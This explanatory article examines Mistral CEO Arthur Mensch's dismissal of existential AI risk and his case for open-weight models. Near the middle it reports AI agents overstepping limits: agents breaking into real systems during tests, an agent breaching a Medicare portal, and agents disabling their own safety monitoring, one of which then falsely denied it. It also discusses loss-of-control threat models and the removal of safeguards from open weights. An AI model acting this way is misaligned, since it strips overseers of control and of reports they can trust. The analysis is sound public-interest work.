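# Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI on existential AI risk and open-weight models

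## Who Arthur Mensch is and what Mistral has released and signed

Arthur Mensch is a French AI researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, the kind of AI that answers questions and writes text and code. Since 2023 he has argued in public that talk of AI ending humanity is a distraction, and that companies should publish their models for anyone to download. The two positions support each other. If AI poses no special danger, companies have little reason to keep their models private, and if private models leave everyone dependent on a few American companies, publishing seems safer.

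Mensch founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Mensch and Lample both entered École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, in 2011. Lacroix came from the École normale supérieure, according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), an account of a talk Mensch gave to students there. Before Mistral, Lample and Lacroix worked at Meta, and Mensch spent nearly three years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he co-wrote the 2022 paper known in the field as "Chinchilla", after the model it introduced.

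That paper examined how to divide a fixed computing budget between making a model bigger and training it on more text. It found that both should grow in equal proportion, which meant that most large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget. Mistral was similarly frugal at the start. In May 2024 Mensch told TIME that the company had spent a little over 25 million euros in twelve months and expected to keep spending a fraction of what its competitors did.

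### What it means to release a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its maker also publishes the training data and code. A closed model is available only through its maker's service. Mensch usually calls open-weight models "open source". Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, points out that purists reject that label for companies that, like Mistral, keep their training data secret. Mensch replied that Mistral has to keep some trade secrets and is "as open as you can be".

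Suppose a bank wants a model to read its loan files. With a closed model, the bank sends each file to the maker's computers, and the maker can monitor the requests, refuse some of them, change the model overnight or cut the bank off. With an open-weight model, the bank copies the weights once and runs the model on its own machines, so the files stay there and nobody can take the model away. A criminal who wants help writing malware can download the same model. Mistral's *Usage Policy* covers activity on the company's own platform, and by its own terms it does not apply to Mistral's open models or to products running on a customer's machines. Much of the dispute over open weights is about how to weigh the benefit to users like the bank against the risk from users like the criminal.

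A foundation model is a general model on which many applications are built, and an application maker is a company that turns one into a product. Mensch wants regulators to concentrate on application makers, which led him to disagree with parts of the EU's AI Act. Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future. Extreme risks include existential risk and other ways AI could cause mass harm, such as by aiding the development or use of biological weapons.

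### The release record

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 with open weights and without built-in safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). Mixtral followed in December. It uses only some parts of its network for each word, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Mistral released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

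Mistral seemed to change its policy in February 2024, when it launched Mistral Large, its best model at the time, only as a paid service. It also announced a deal with Microsoft, which would offer Mistral's models to its customers and supply Mistral with computing power. Critics said the company had abandoned its principles. When TIME asked Mensch that May why he had changed his approach, he denied that he had. He said Mistral had always meant to offer leading open models together with paid "premium features", and always would. He expected developers to start with the free models and move to the paid ones when they wanted better performance or less maintenance.

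Outsiders cannot check what Mistral intended in 2023, but its later releases were less closed than the critics feared. Willison's blog post *Mistral Large 2* reports that anyone could download the weights of that model, released in July 2024, but the licence allowed only research and non-commercial use, and businesses had to go through Mistral's paid service. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, had no public weights, but Willison (2025) observed in *Medium is the new large* that customers could host it themselves on as few as four graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* describe weights that customers hold but the public cannot get as highly confidential, and oblige the customer to report any leak immediately.

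Mistral made its flagship model open-weight on 2 December 2025 with Mistral Large 3, under what it described as a permissive licence. In June 2026 Mensch promised that the company's coming models would be open-weight too. Mistral Large 4 was the main test of that promise. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported the public preview on 6 October of a model with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, trained for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in Mistral's European data centres. The company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights on 27 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that they appeared two days late, on 29 October.

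So Mensch kept the promise, and the premium tier he had called permanent no longer includes the flagship. But Franzen expected the weights to come under a custom Mistral licence, which can restrict how people use the weights they download, as the licence for Large 2 did. In early 2025 Mensch had contrasted Mistral's Apache licence with Meta's more restrictive terms.

In its announcement, Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It reports a narrow lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work at the command line, where Large 4 scores 41% and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scores 40%. On an index of finding and patching software flaws, Large 4 scores 51%, below the 57% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight Chinese model. When graders compared coding answers without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of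 cases. Mistral is near the front among open-weight models and some way behind the best closed ones. Much of what Large 4 can do was already available from Chinese open-weight models, which matters for any argument about how much Mistral's releases add to the world's dangers.

### The summits and the signatures

Mensch made many of his statements about AI risk around a series of international summits, where Mistral also made its formal promises. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 had "impact"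 as its theme and focused mainly on who benefits from AI, especially in developing countries.

*Safety Testing* (2023), a UK government statement by the chair of the Bletchley summit, lists Mistral among ten industry participants who "recognised the importance" of working with governments to test new models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". It calls for testing before and after release and gives developers a responsibility to carry out safety tests. It sets no deadlines or penalties, and a chair's summary is weaker than a signed pledge. Still, Mistral might have stayed off the list if it had thought such risks were imaginary.

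The Seoul commitments were more demanding. AGORA's archive copy of the official document, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists Mistral AI among the companies that agreed to them. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess severe risks from its models and at what point it would consider them intolerable. If a company cannot keep the risks below that point, it is to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The companies were expected to have their frameworks ready for the Paris summit.

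In the same month, TIME asked Mensch whether he could imagine a model whose capabilities would make him withhold the weights, or not deploy it at all. He answered, "Not in the foreseeable future." That sat awkwardly with a framework of the Seoul kind, which has to describe such a case.

Mistral missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A December 2025 copy shows twelve companies with published frameworks and six signatories without one, including Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, also found that Mistral had not published a framework, almost sixteen months after the Paris summit. Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed at Seoul, and only Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had signed without publishing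 a framework. Neither source covers the months since, in which Mistral released Large 4.

The index also gave Mistral an F overall and the lowest score of the nine. That grade deserves some caution because the Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, its reviewers include prominent advocates of the view that Mensch rejects, and one of the six domains they graded is "existential safety". Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had only public material. The absence of a framework does not depend on anyone's grading, and METR had recorded it separately.

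Mistral has done some of the work that a safety framework would describe. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Outside testers spent weeks on Large 4 before its weights became public, and Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests on a set of cybersecurity prompts. The Seoul commitments also called for a limit, stated publicly in advance, beyond which the company would not release a model, and these steps do not set one.

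The third document is the EU's code of practice for foundation models, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Mistral AI as a signatory, without the restriction it notes for Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (MLex, 2025) reported that Mistral was on the initial list of 1 August 2025.

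It is less clear whether the code obliges Mistral to have a safety framework. The code's safety chapter requires one, but the European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk", the law's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Mistral classifies Large 3 in its public register as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk. By that classification, Mistral could sign the whole code and have no obligations under the safety chapter.

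Large 4 makes that reading hard to sustain. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's chips of this generation can each perform around 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, so 4,000 of them could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ in sixty days. Training runs often achieve something like a third of the maximum, which would put Large 4 at roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵. This is a rough estimate from press figures, but Mistral would have to have used its chips unusually inefficiently to stay under the threshold. If Large 4 is over it, the safety chapter applies unless Mistral persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Even if the chapter applies, the public might not see a full framework, because the code has companies submit it to the EU's AI Office and requires a published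 summary only where that helps to manage the risks. Mistral's obligation to publish a document still comes from its Seoul commitment.

### What Mistral sells

Mistral gives away the weights of some of its models and makes money from other products and services. In 2025, Goldman listed Mistral's sources of revenue as premium closed models, a platform on which businesses build and customise AI applications, and subscriptions to its chat assistant. Customers included the insurer Axa, the food company Mars and the network equipment maker Cisco. Mensch told TIME that for customers who want full control, Mistral installs its software on their own systems, "and then we disappear from the loop". By 2026, Mistral was also selling computing services from European data centres.

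Mistral's main competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, far richer companies whose warnings and power Mensch criticises. *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) reports that, at the model's release, Mensch put Mistral's total funding at roughly $6 billion over three years, against "hundreds of billions" for other laboratories. Mistral cannot outspend its competitors, so it offers a strong model that the customer keeps, which they mostly do not. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mensch calls what they would gain sovereignty, meaning the ability to run, inspect and adapt AI without a foreign supplier's permission.

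Nearly all of his public arguments therefore coincide with his company's interests. Mistral gains customers if buyers come to see dependence on American services as a danger, and it loses the main thing that sets it apart if governments decide that publishing weights is too risky. His preference for regulating applications over foundation models would also shift legal duties from Mistral to its business customers. His assurances about safety therefore need support from people who do not work for Mistral, and a published framework would have given them something to examine. These interests do not show that he is wrong, and his rivals also have commercial reasons to favour closed models.

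## Why Mensch calls existential risk a distraction

Mensch usually makes three claims together against talk of existential risk: the extreme scenarios are speculative, the companies voicing them profit by entrenching their own position, and attention to them hides harms AI is already causing. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could exaggerate a real danger for profit.

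### What he has said since 2023

Mensch took up the subject around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Buteau, citing a statement Mensch made after the summit among other sources, reports that he considered existential risk ill-defined and did not want debate about it to displace practical work on deployed models, such as evaluating their outputs and handling bias. On 16 November, Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C and wrote that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework" (reproduced in Willison, 2023).

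In April 2024, Mensch discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs tasks as well as people or better. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the New York Times. He added that he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI, according to Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*. Even if he fairly describes how some people talk about AGI, this gives no reason to think that engineers cannot build it. Buteau also records a milder view, that AGI is the direction of technological progress and much work remains.

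Mensch was more pointed in February 2026. At the New Delhi summit that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "true superintelligence" could appear within a couple of years and suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, including its use to make biological weapons. When Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about such warnings on 20 February, he said they were mostly "distraction tactics", a phrase Le Monde used in its headline. He called the extreme risks "still science fiction" and the speeches about them "largely diversions, very deliberately crafted".

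On 12 May he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. A deputy asked whether Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, was as powerful as people said. Mensch replied that one American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, according to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He did not dispute the ability, but said it had been growing linearly and predictably for six months at every company at once, and that Mistral's own models could find all the flaws credited to Mythos. He did not say whether they had found those flaws first or only after someone had pointed them out, which is easier. If he was right, more companies had a dangerous capability than Anthropic's publicity suggested, which is not reassuring. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against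 letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* noted that the EU was then negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their most capable cybersecurity models.

By June he was applying the phrase to both companies' calls for regulation. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported his view that the companies simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up. On 15 September, as calls to slow and regulate AI multiplied in the United States, Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). Two weeks later Mensch told CNBC that the American debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). On 8 October, while promoting Large 4 on France Inter, he again played down apocalyptic risks,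 according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

### The harms he puts first

In New Delhi, Mensch said the real near-term risk was AI's "massive influence on how people think and how they vote". When millions of people use the same assistant, its maker's choices about how it handles loaded questions reach all of them. He had earlier described assistants such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as potential "thought control instruments". He told the inquiry that deciding how a model answers is a kind of editorial choice. He said Mistral's policy is to follow the user's instructions with as little bias as possible, but he did not claim to have solved the problem.

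His other worry is that people who rely on AI stop thinking. He told the inquiry that people tend to be a little lazy, and that the more a machine does for them, the less they reflect. Suppose an official who has to approve a benefit claim reads only the AI's summary of the file. The machine has then largely made the decision, even though the official signs it. Mensch said that about ten designers at Mistral are trying to keep users alert and give them enough information to judge for themselves. His own company also shows how quickly people can stop using a skill. He said that Mistral's engineers no longer write code but describe what they want to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

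Both worries are reasonable, but he gave the inquiry no measurements of either. Political influence through chatbots is also mainly a problem with his rivals' products, since he told the same inquiry that Mistral's consumer business was not significant. Benoit (2026) shares his suspicion of existential-risk talk in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, but says it hides other harms, such as energy use and threatened jobs. Those harms also apply to Mistral, which runs data centres and sells automation. Mensch did raise them under oath, calling the combination of disappearing or changing jobs, competition for electricity and a growing trade deficit "quite explosive".

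### How speculative the extreme scenarios are

"Ill-defined" was a stronger complaint in 2023 than it is now. At Seoul, Mistral agreed to set out limits on severe risk, and such limits are one way to define the danger. AGI also has a workable definition. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025) describes it as AI that reaches at least human level on all cognitive tasks, and lists it as a stated target of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People can disagree, without invoking God, about whether anyone will build it.

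The usual argument for existential risk starts from the idea that an AI able to do AI research could build better AI, which could build better AI again. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Such an AI could be hard to control, because developers shape models partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and this works less well once people can no longer judge the answers. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote that there was no solution for "steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* recounts. The argument then supposes that a very capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that by the time they notice, they cannot stop it.

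Some evidence now supports the first part of this argument. CeSIA's *La dernière invention ?*, a June 2026 newsletter from a French AI safety centre, reports that Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and that models now score almost perfectly on nearly all the tests researchers designed in 2023 and 2024. Mensch also testified that delegating work to an agent for a whole day had been possible for only six months, and that Mistral's productivity had doubled in that time. None of this amounts to an explosion, and CeSIA notes that computing power will probably limit the pace for a long while and that new ideas may get harder to find. Scientists disagree about whether AI will soon replace AI researchers altogether, though CeSIA says most of them find it at least plausible.

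Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether people can control AI agents. In July Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems, according to Constantin, who cites CNBC. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying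 explanation.

In these cases agents went beyond limits their makers expected to hold, some of them in real systems belonging to other people. That is good evidence that leading companies cannot yet reliably predict or contain what they build, but much weaker evidence of existential risk. The incidents do not show an agent with lasting goals of its own or one that people could not stop, and nobody reported irreparable damage. The monitoring cases are the most worrying because people depend on monitoring to catch everything else. But an agent that is too persistent about finishing a task is very different from one whose goal is to be free of human control, and OpenAI could not say for certain what it had seen.

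"Science fiction" is still a fair description of confident forecasts that AI will kill everyone. It no longer fits the claim that capable agents may act outside their makers' control, because some already have on a small scale. It was also never an answer to Amodei's point about biological weapons, a threat that requires only a malicious person and a helpful model.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within twenty years, or about 1.1% a year if spread evenly, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). This is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases to count, so Mensch can fairly call it speculative. But a speculative risk can still justify precautions if the harm would be large enough. Mensch's fear about elections is also partly a forecast,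 and he does not dismiss it for that reason.

Some of Hinton's warnings do not fit Mensch's division between present harms and science fiction. *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Hinton expects an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, such as a huge failure of the power supply or the banks, and wants someone to check models before companies release them. Such a disaster would be neither a present harm nor the end of humanity.

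Mensch's remark that progress is linear and predictable does little to support his argument. If models get steadily better at attacking software, defenders have more time to prepare, but the attacks still get worse. CeSIA also says that models have often passed difficult tests well before experts expected them to. In October, Mensch himself claimed a "technological leap" for Large 4, although one company can leap forward while the whole industry advances steadily.

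### Who profits from the warnings

Mensch argues that regulation protects large companies. He told the inquiry that rules impose extra costs which only solid companies can bear, and that the American firms have far more lobbyists in Brussels to influence how the rules apply. Mistral had about 1,000 employees at the time, with five people working on compliance. He called this tiresome but manageable, and said it would frighten off someone starting a company. On those figures, the rules protect Mistral from newcomers as well as OpenAI from Mistral.

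If every laboratory paused at once, the American companies would keep their lead over Mistral. Mensch told CNBC that this lead was "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next-generation model to close the gap "very significantly". So he has a commercial reason to oppose a pause even if the danger is real, just as his rivals may have a commercial reason to want one. Hogg similarly suggested in 2024 that Mensch's wish for light regulation might explain some of his dismissiveness. Mensch has also made alarming forecasts that favour his own company, warning the inquiry that in two years it would be too late for Europe to invest and that France risked becoming a "vassal state".

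People with no models to sell make the same accusation as Mensch. *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), from the French trade-union magazine NVO, argues that belief in an existential threat lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation. Even CeSIA, which takes the danger seriously, says that AI companies have an obvious interest in seeming close to AI that improves itself, because part of their value depends on investors believing they are. In a post that Constantin quotes, the White House adviser David Sacks told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic".

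The accusation is plausible, but not everything the companies do fits it. The day before Mensch spoke to CNBC, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model did not meet its safety standards. Cancelling a launch means giving up revenue, so advertising is an unlikely motive, though outsiders cannot rule out other reasons for the decision.

A motive doesn't show whether a warning is true, and a locksmith who profits from warning people about burglars can still be right. People also feared losing control of AI before the companies existed. According to CeSIA, Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultra-intelligent machine soon, and in 1998 he changed "survival" to "extinction". Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people who voice the fear today, do not sell models that compete with Mistral's. Bengio is a professor at the Université de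 Montréal and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. He does have a reputation and a research programme invested in the subject.

On 8 June 2026, Ifri, a French institute for international affairs, hosted a dialogue between Mensch and Hinton titled *AI and Systemic Risks*.

### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different kinds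 of harm. If Mensch is right, the catastrophe headlines should have made people less worried about immediate harms.

The headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. This is strong evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes ordinary readers worry less about another. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading some headlines. Mensch's complaint is also about governments, which have limited time and money and can't assign the same specialists to rogue AI and election manipulation at once.

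The evidence about governments is thinner, and much of it does not support him. After Bletchley, four British academies asked for action on both immediate effects and existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*). According to Globethics' *Safety vs Innovation?*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, covers manipulation, loss of control, biological weapons, effects on jobs and the weakening of critical thinking. That list includes both of the harms Mensch puts first.

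Existential risk lost ground at the Paris summit of February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the United States wanted the final statement to mention neither existential risk nor AI's environmental impact. If the distraction argument were right, dropping the extreme scenarios should have left more room for present harms such as environmental damage. One summit proves little, but this one suggests that people who dislike regulation may resist both subjects, and that the two compete less than Mensch supposes.

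### What changed in September 2026

Before September, Mensch mostly said that the warnings concealed his rivals' power over information, but in the CNBC interview he said they concealed negligence. Negligence means failing to take proper care over a real hazard, so in making the accusation he conceded that the hazard exists. He went on to describe it, saying that agents with many tools are very dynamic, "so they can go and do things that you do not ...". Companies therefore need systems that can contain these agents, and Mistral supplies its business customers with tools to monitor theirs.

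The Australian case partly supports him, since a government that waits three months to learn of a breach has good reason to speak of negligence. The safety debate is harder to see as a "cover", because Anthropic described its three incidents itself and much of the public learned about these agents' failures through that debate.

This was a smaller change in his views than it might seem. In May, before most of these incidents became public, he had already told the inquiry that security was a real issue once models take irreversible actions, such as running code or operating supply chains, and that Mistral had a team working on it. In October he was still playing down the risk of an apocalypse. He most likely has accepted the near-term hazards of agents for some time and still rejects existential risk.

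But the two are less separate than he suggests, because many stories about losing control of AI also begin with an agent that does something unexpected and gets past the systems meant to contain it. Mensch evidently expects monitoring and containment to keep working as agents become more capable, while the people he criticises fear that they will not. Who is right about this engineering question does not depend on the companies' motives.

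## The argument that open weights make AI safer

Whether containment keeps working depends partly on who can study the models. Mensch thinks everyone should be able to, and that publishing weights therefore makes AI safer. He made this argument most fully in his May 2024 interview with TIME, when asked whether he would ever hold a model back.

Mensch said that a model is a "neutral tool", a more abstract kind of programming language. Criminals write malware in C, the language underneath much of the world's software, but nobody has banned it. He also said that Mistral's models have "predictable capabilities", so the company presumably won't discover dangerous ones after release. He argued that open source is the only way people have found to govern software collectively, and that the safest technologies today are open source. He concluded that publishing a model carries no risk and that regulators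 should control the quality of the applications people build with it.

The reasons given for that conclusion don't fully support it. C has helped many criminals, and people accept that because the language is so useful to everyone else. The same reasoning could show that publishing weights is worth the risk, but not that there is no risk.

Mensch had earlier signed a more careful version of this argument, Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually had more than 1,800 signatories. The statement admits that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities" and that malicious people can abuse them, but argues that closed models have the same problems and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It rejects the idea that tight private control is the only protection against large-scale harm. Someone could agree with all of that and still want to keep a few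 especially dangerous models private.

That December, Midha and Mensch (2023) discussed misconceptions about open source in *Safety in Numbers*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z. The title fairly summarizes the idea that software gets safer as more people examine it. Anjney Midha, the host, had also signed the Mozilla letter, and his firm was an investor in Mistral.

### Mistral 7B and the application maker

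Mensch had already acted on the argument with Mistral 7B, which would give detailed instructions for making a bomb when ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused. "It was not a mistake," he told a conference, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to ensure safety was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. He put the responsibility on the application maker and said companies like Mistral should supply the tools for adding safeguards.

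This makes some sense. A homework app for children and a program for a bomb-disposal unit need different limits, and the people who build them know their users better than Mistral does. But the plan works only where there is an application maker. Someone who downloads the weights and uses the model directly has no company in between to add safeguards, and a person who wants to build a bomb will not add them.

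Mistral left guardrails out on purpose in 2023 but now advertises them as a strength. It says Large 4 has built-in guardrails that distinguish defensive security work from attacks. Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests, and on the same prompts Mistral measured refusal rates of 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

### The dispute over the AI Act

Disagreement over who should be responsible also held up the EU's AI Act in late 2023. The European Parliament wanted requirements for foundation models, and Spain, which was chairing the governments' side of the talks, wanted them in two tiers. France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with few requirements. Mensch also opposed rules for the models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in the statement that Willison (2023) reproduced.

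Aviation authorities do regulate engines, certifying them separately from the aircraft that carry them. One flawed engine design can end up in thousands of planes. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* made a similar point about AI, calling foundation models a "single failure point". It argued that application makers can reduce factual mistakes, but that biases in the training data will affect the results whatever those makers do.

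Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies foundation models, called it "myopic" to place all the burdens on application developers, because model companies often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts. It proposed disclosure rules for all commercial models. The models with the greatest impact on society would also need outside audits, incident reports and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Leaving out legal staff, the centre estimated that describing the data sources, summarising the data and reporting risks would carry some cost, and that almost all other disclosures would cost very little. It asked companies that complained about costs to say which items were expensive.

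The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Many of these companies would build applications, and Mensch's plan would make them responsible for the safety of models they had not built.

The final law has two tiers of duties. Providers of all foundation models have some duties, which are lighter for openly licensed models. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, have heavier duties, including testing and incident reporting, even if the model is openly licensed.

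That threshold is now within reach of a company of Mistral's size. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, identified the 4,000 chips that trained Large 4 as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model. At the chip speed and one-third efficiency assumed earlier, they would need this long to reach it:

10²⁵ ÷ (4,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 3 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 35 days

With the 3,800 chips that Mistral itself reports, the figure is about 37 days. Both figures are well under the roughly two months that training reportedly took. An estimate based on the amount of training text is less conclusive. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 49 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion fragments. That amount is plausible for a leading model, but it isn't certain that Mistral used that much. Mistral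 also used computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback, and this counts towards the total.

Mensch has since accepted the law. He told TIME that it was "very workable" because Mistral already met its constraints, though he worried about having to reveal trade secrets about training data. In March 2025 he said it may have been premature and "too tech-focused" but was "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He did not think regulation was Europe's biggest problem, and named market fragmentation as one of the major challenges. These remarks are consistent with Stanford's guess that compliance would be fairly cheap. They do not settle whether governments should regulate models at all, though his criticism of the law's focus on technology suggests that he still prefers to regulate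 uses.

### Where the comparison with C breaks down

Like C, models have legitimate and criminal uses that the maker cannot separate in advance. But someone who wants to write malware in C has to already know how, whereas Mistral 7B supplied the bomb instructions.

The comparison with C also suits the agents of 2026 much less well than it suited the chatbots of 2023, because a programming language does not act. In October Mensch said that Large 4 can run "for hours and hours" on tasks, according to Journal du Net. A user can state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing breached the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Nolan recounts.

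Mensch's point about predictability is partly right. Research like the Chinchilla paper, which he co-wrote, helps developers estimate how well a model will perform overall for a given size and amount of training. They can't use it to predict which particular abilities will appear or what an agent will do with them. Constantin reported that Mensch himself said in September that agents with many tools do unexpected things. The model largely determines how an agent uses its tools, which weakens a reply Mensch could make, that the application maker is responsible because it supplies them.

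Large 4 also improved between the preview and the release of the weights, when three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. Outside testers were examining the model during those weeks. Unless Mistral kept giving them updated versions, they spent much of that time on a weaker model than the one the public received.

### Inspection and repair

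Open-source software gets safer when somebody reads the code, finds a faulty line and proposes a fix. The maintainers then publish it, and users install it because the flaw put them at risk.

Published weights allow only some of this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute says that certain kinds of safety research require access to weights. Outsiders can also test a model that its provider cannot quietly change. Closed models mostly deny outsiders these benefits. But weights are more like a finished program than its source code. Nobody can yet read a trillion numbers and work out how the model will behave in a new situation, and Mistral does not publish the training data that might help explain it.

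Repair is harder still because, once weights are public, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", according to the International AI Safety Report. The Brussels think tank CFG quotes this in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* and adds that removing safeguards takes little expertise or money, and that thousands of versions of advanced models without safeguards are already free to download. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, and standard tests can miss the change.

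Old copies of ordinary software survive too, but the people who run them usually want the fix, while someone who uses a model for crime does not want its safeguards back. Mistral's 96.6% therefore applies to Large 4 as the company published it, and is weak evidence of what a determined attacker would face.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. Mistral points out that attackers increasingly bypass them, but the provider can then fix the weakness or ban the user. *The safety penalty*, by Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, reports that state-sponsored attackers who lost access to leading closed models moved to models they ran themselves. The bans evidently worked, but self-hosted models gave the attackers an alternative.

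### How much a release adds

None of this matters much if a published model adds little to what criminals can already do. Researchers call the harm a release adds "marginal risk", and the evidence on it is the best support for Mensch's position.

"Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the assumption that anyone who can get instructions can follow them. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and its results may not hold for people with some training. The models were also more than a year older than Large 4.

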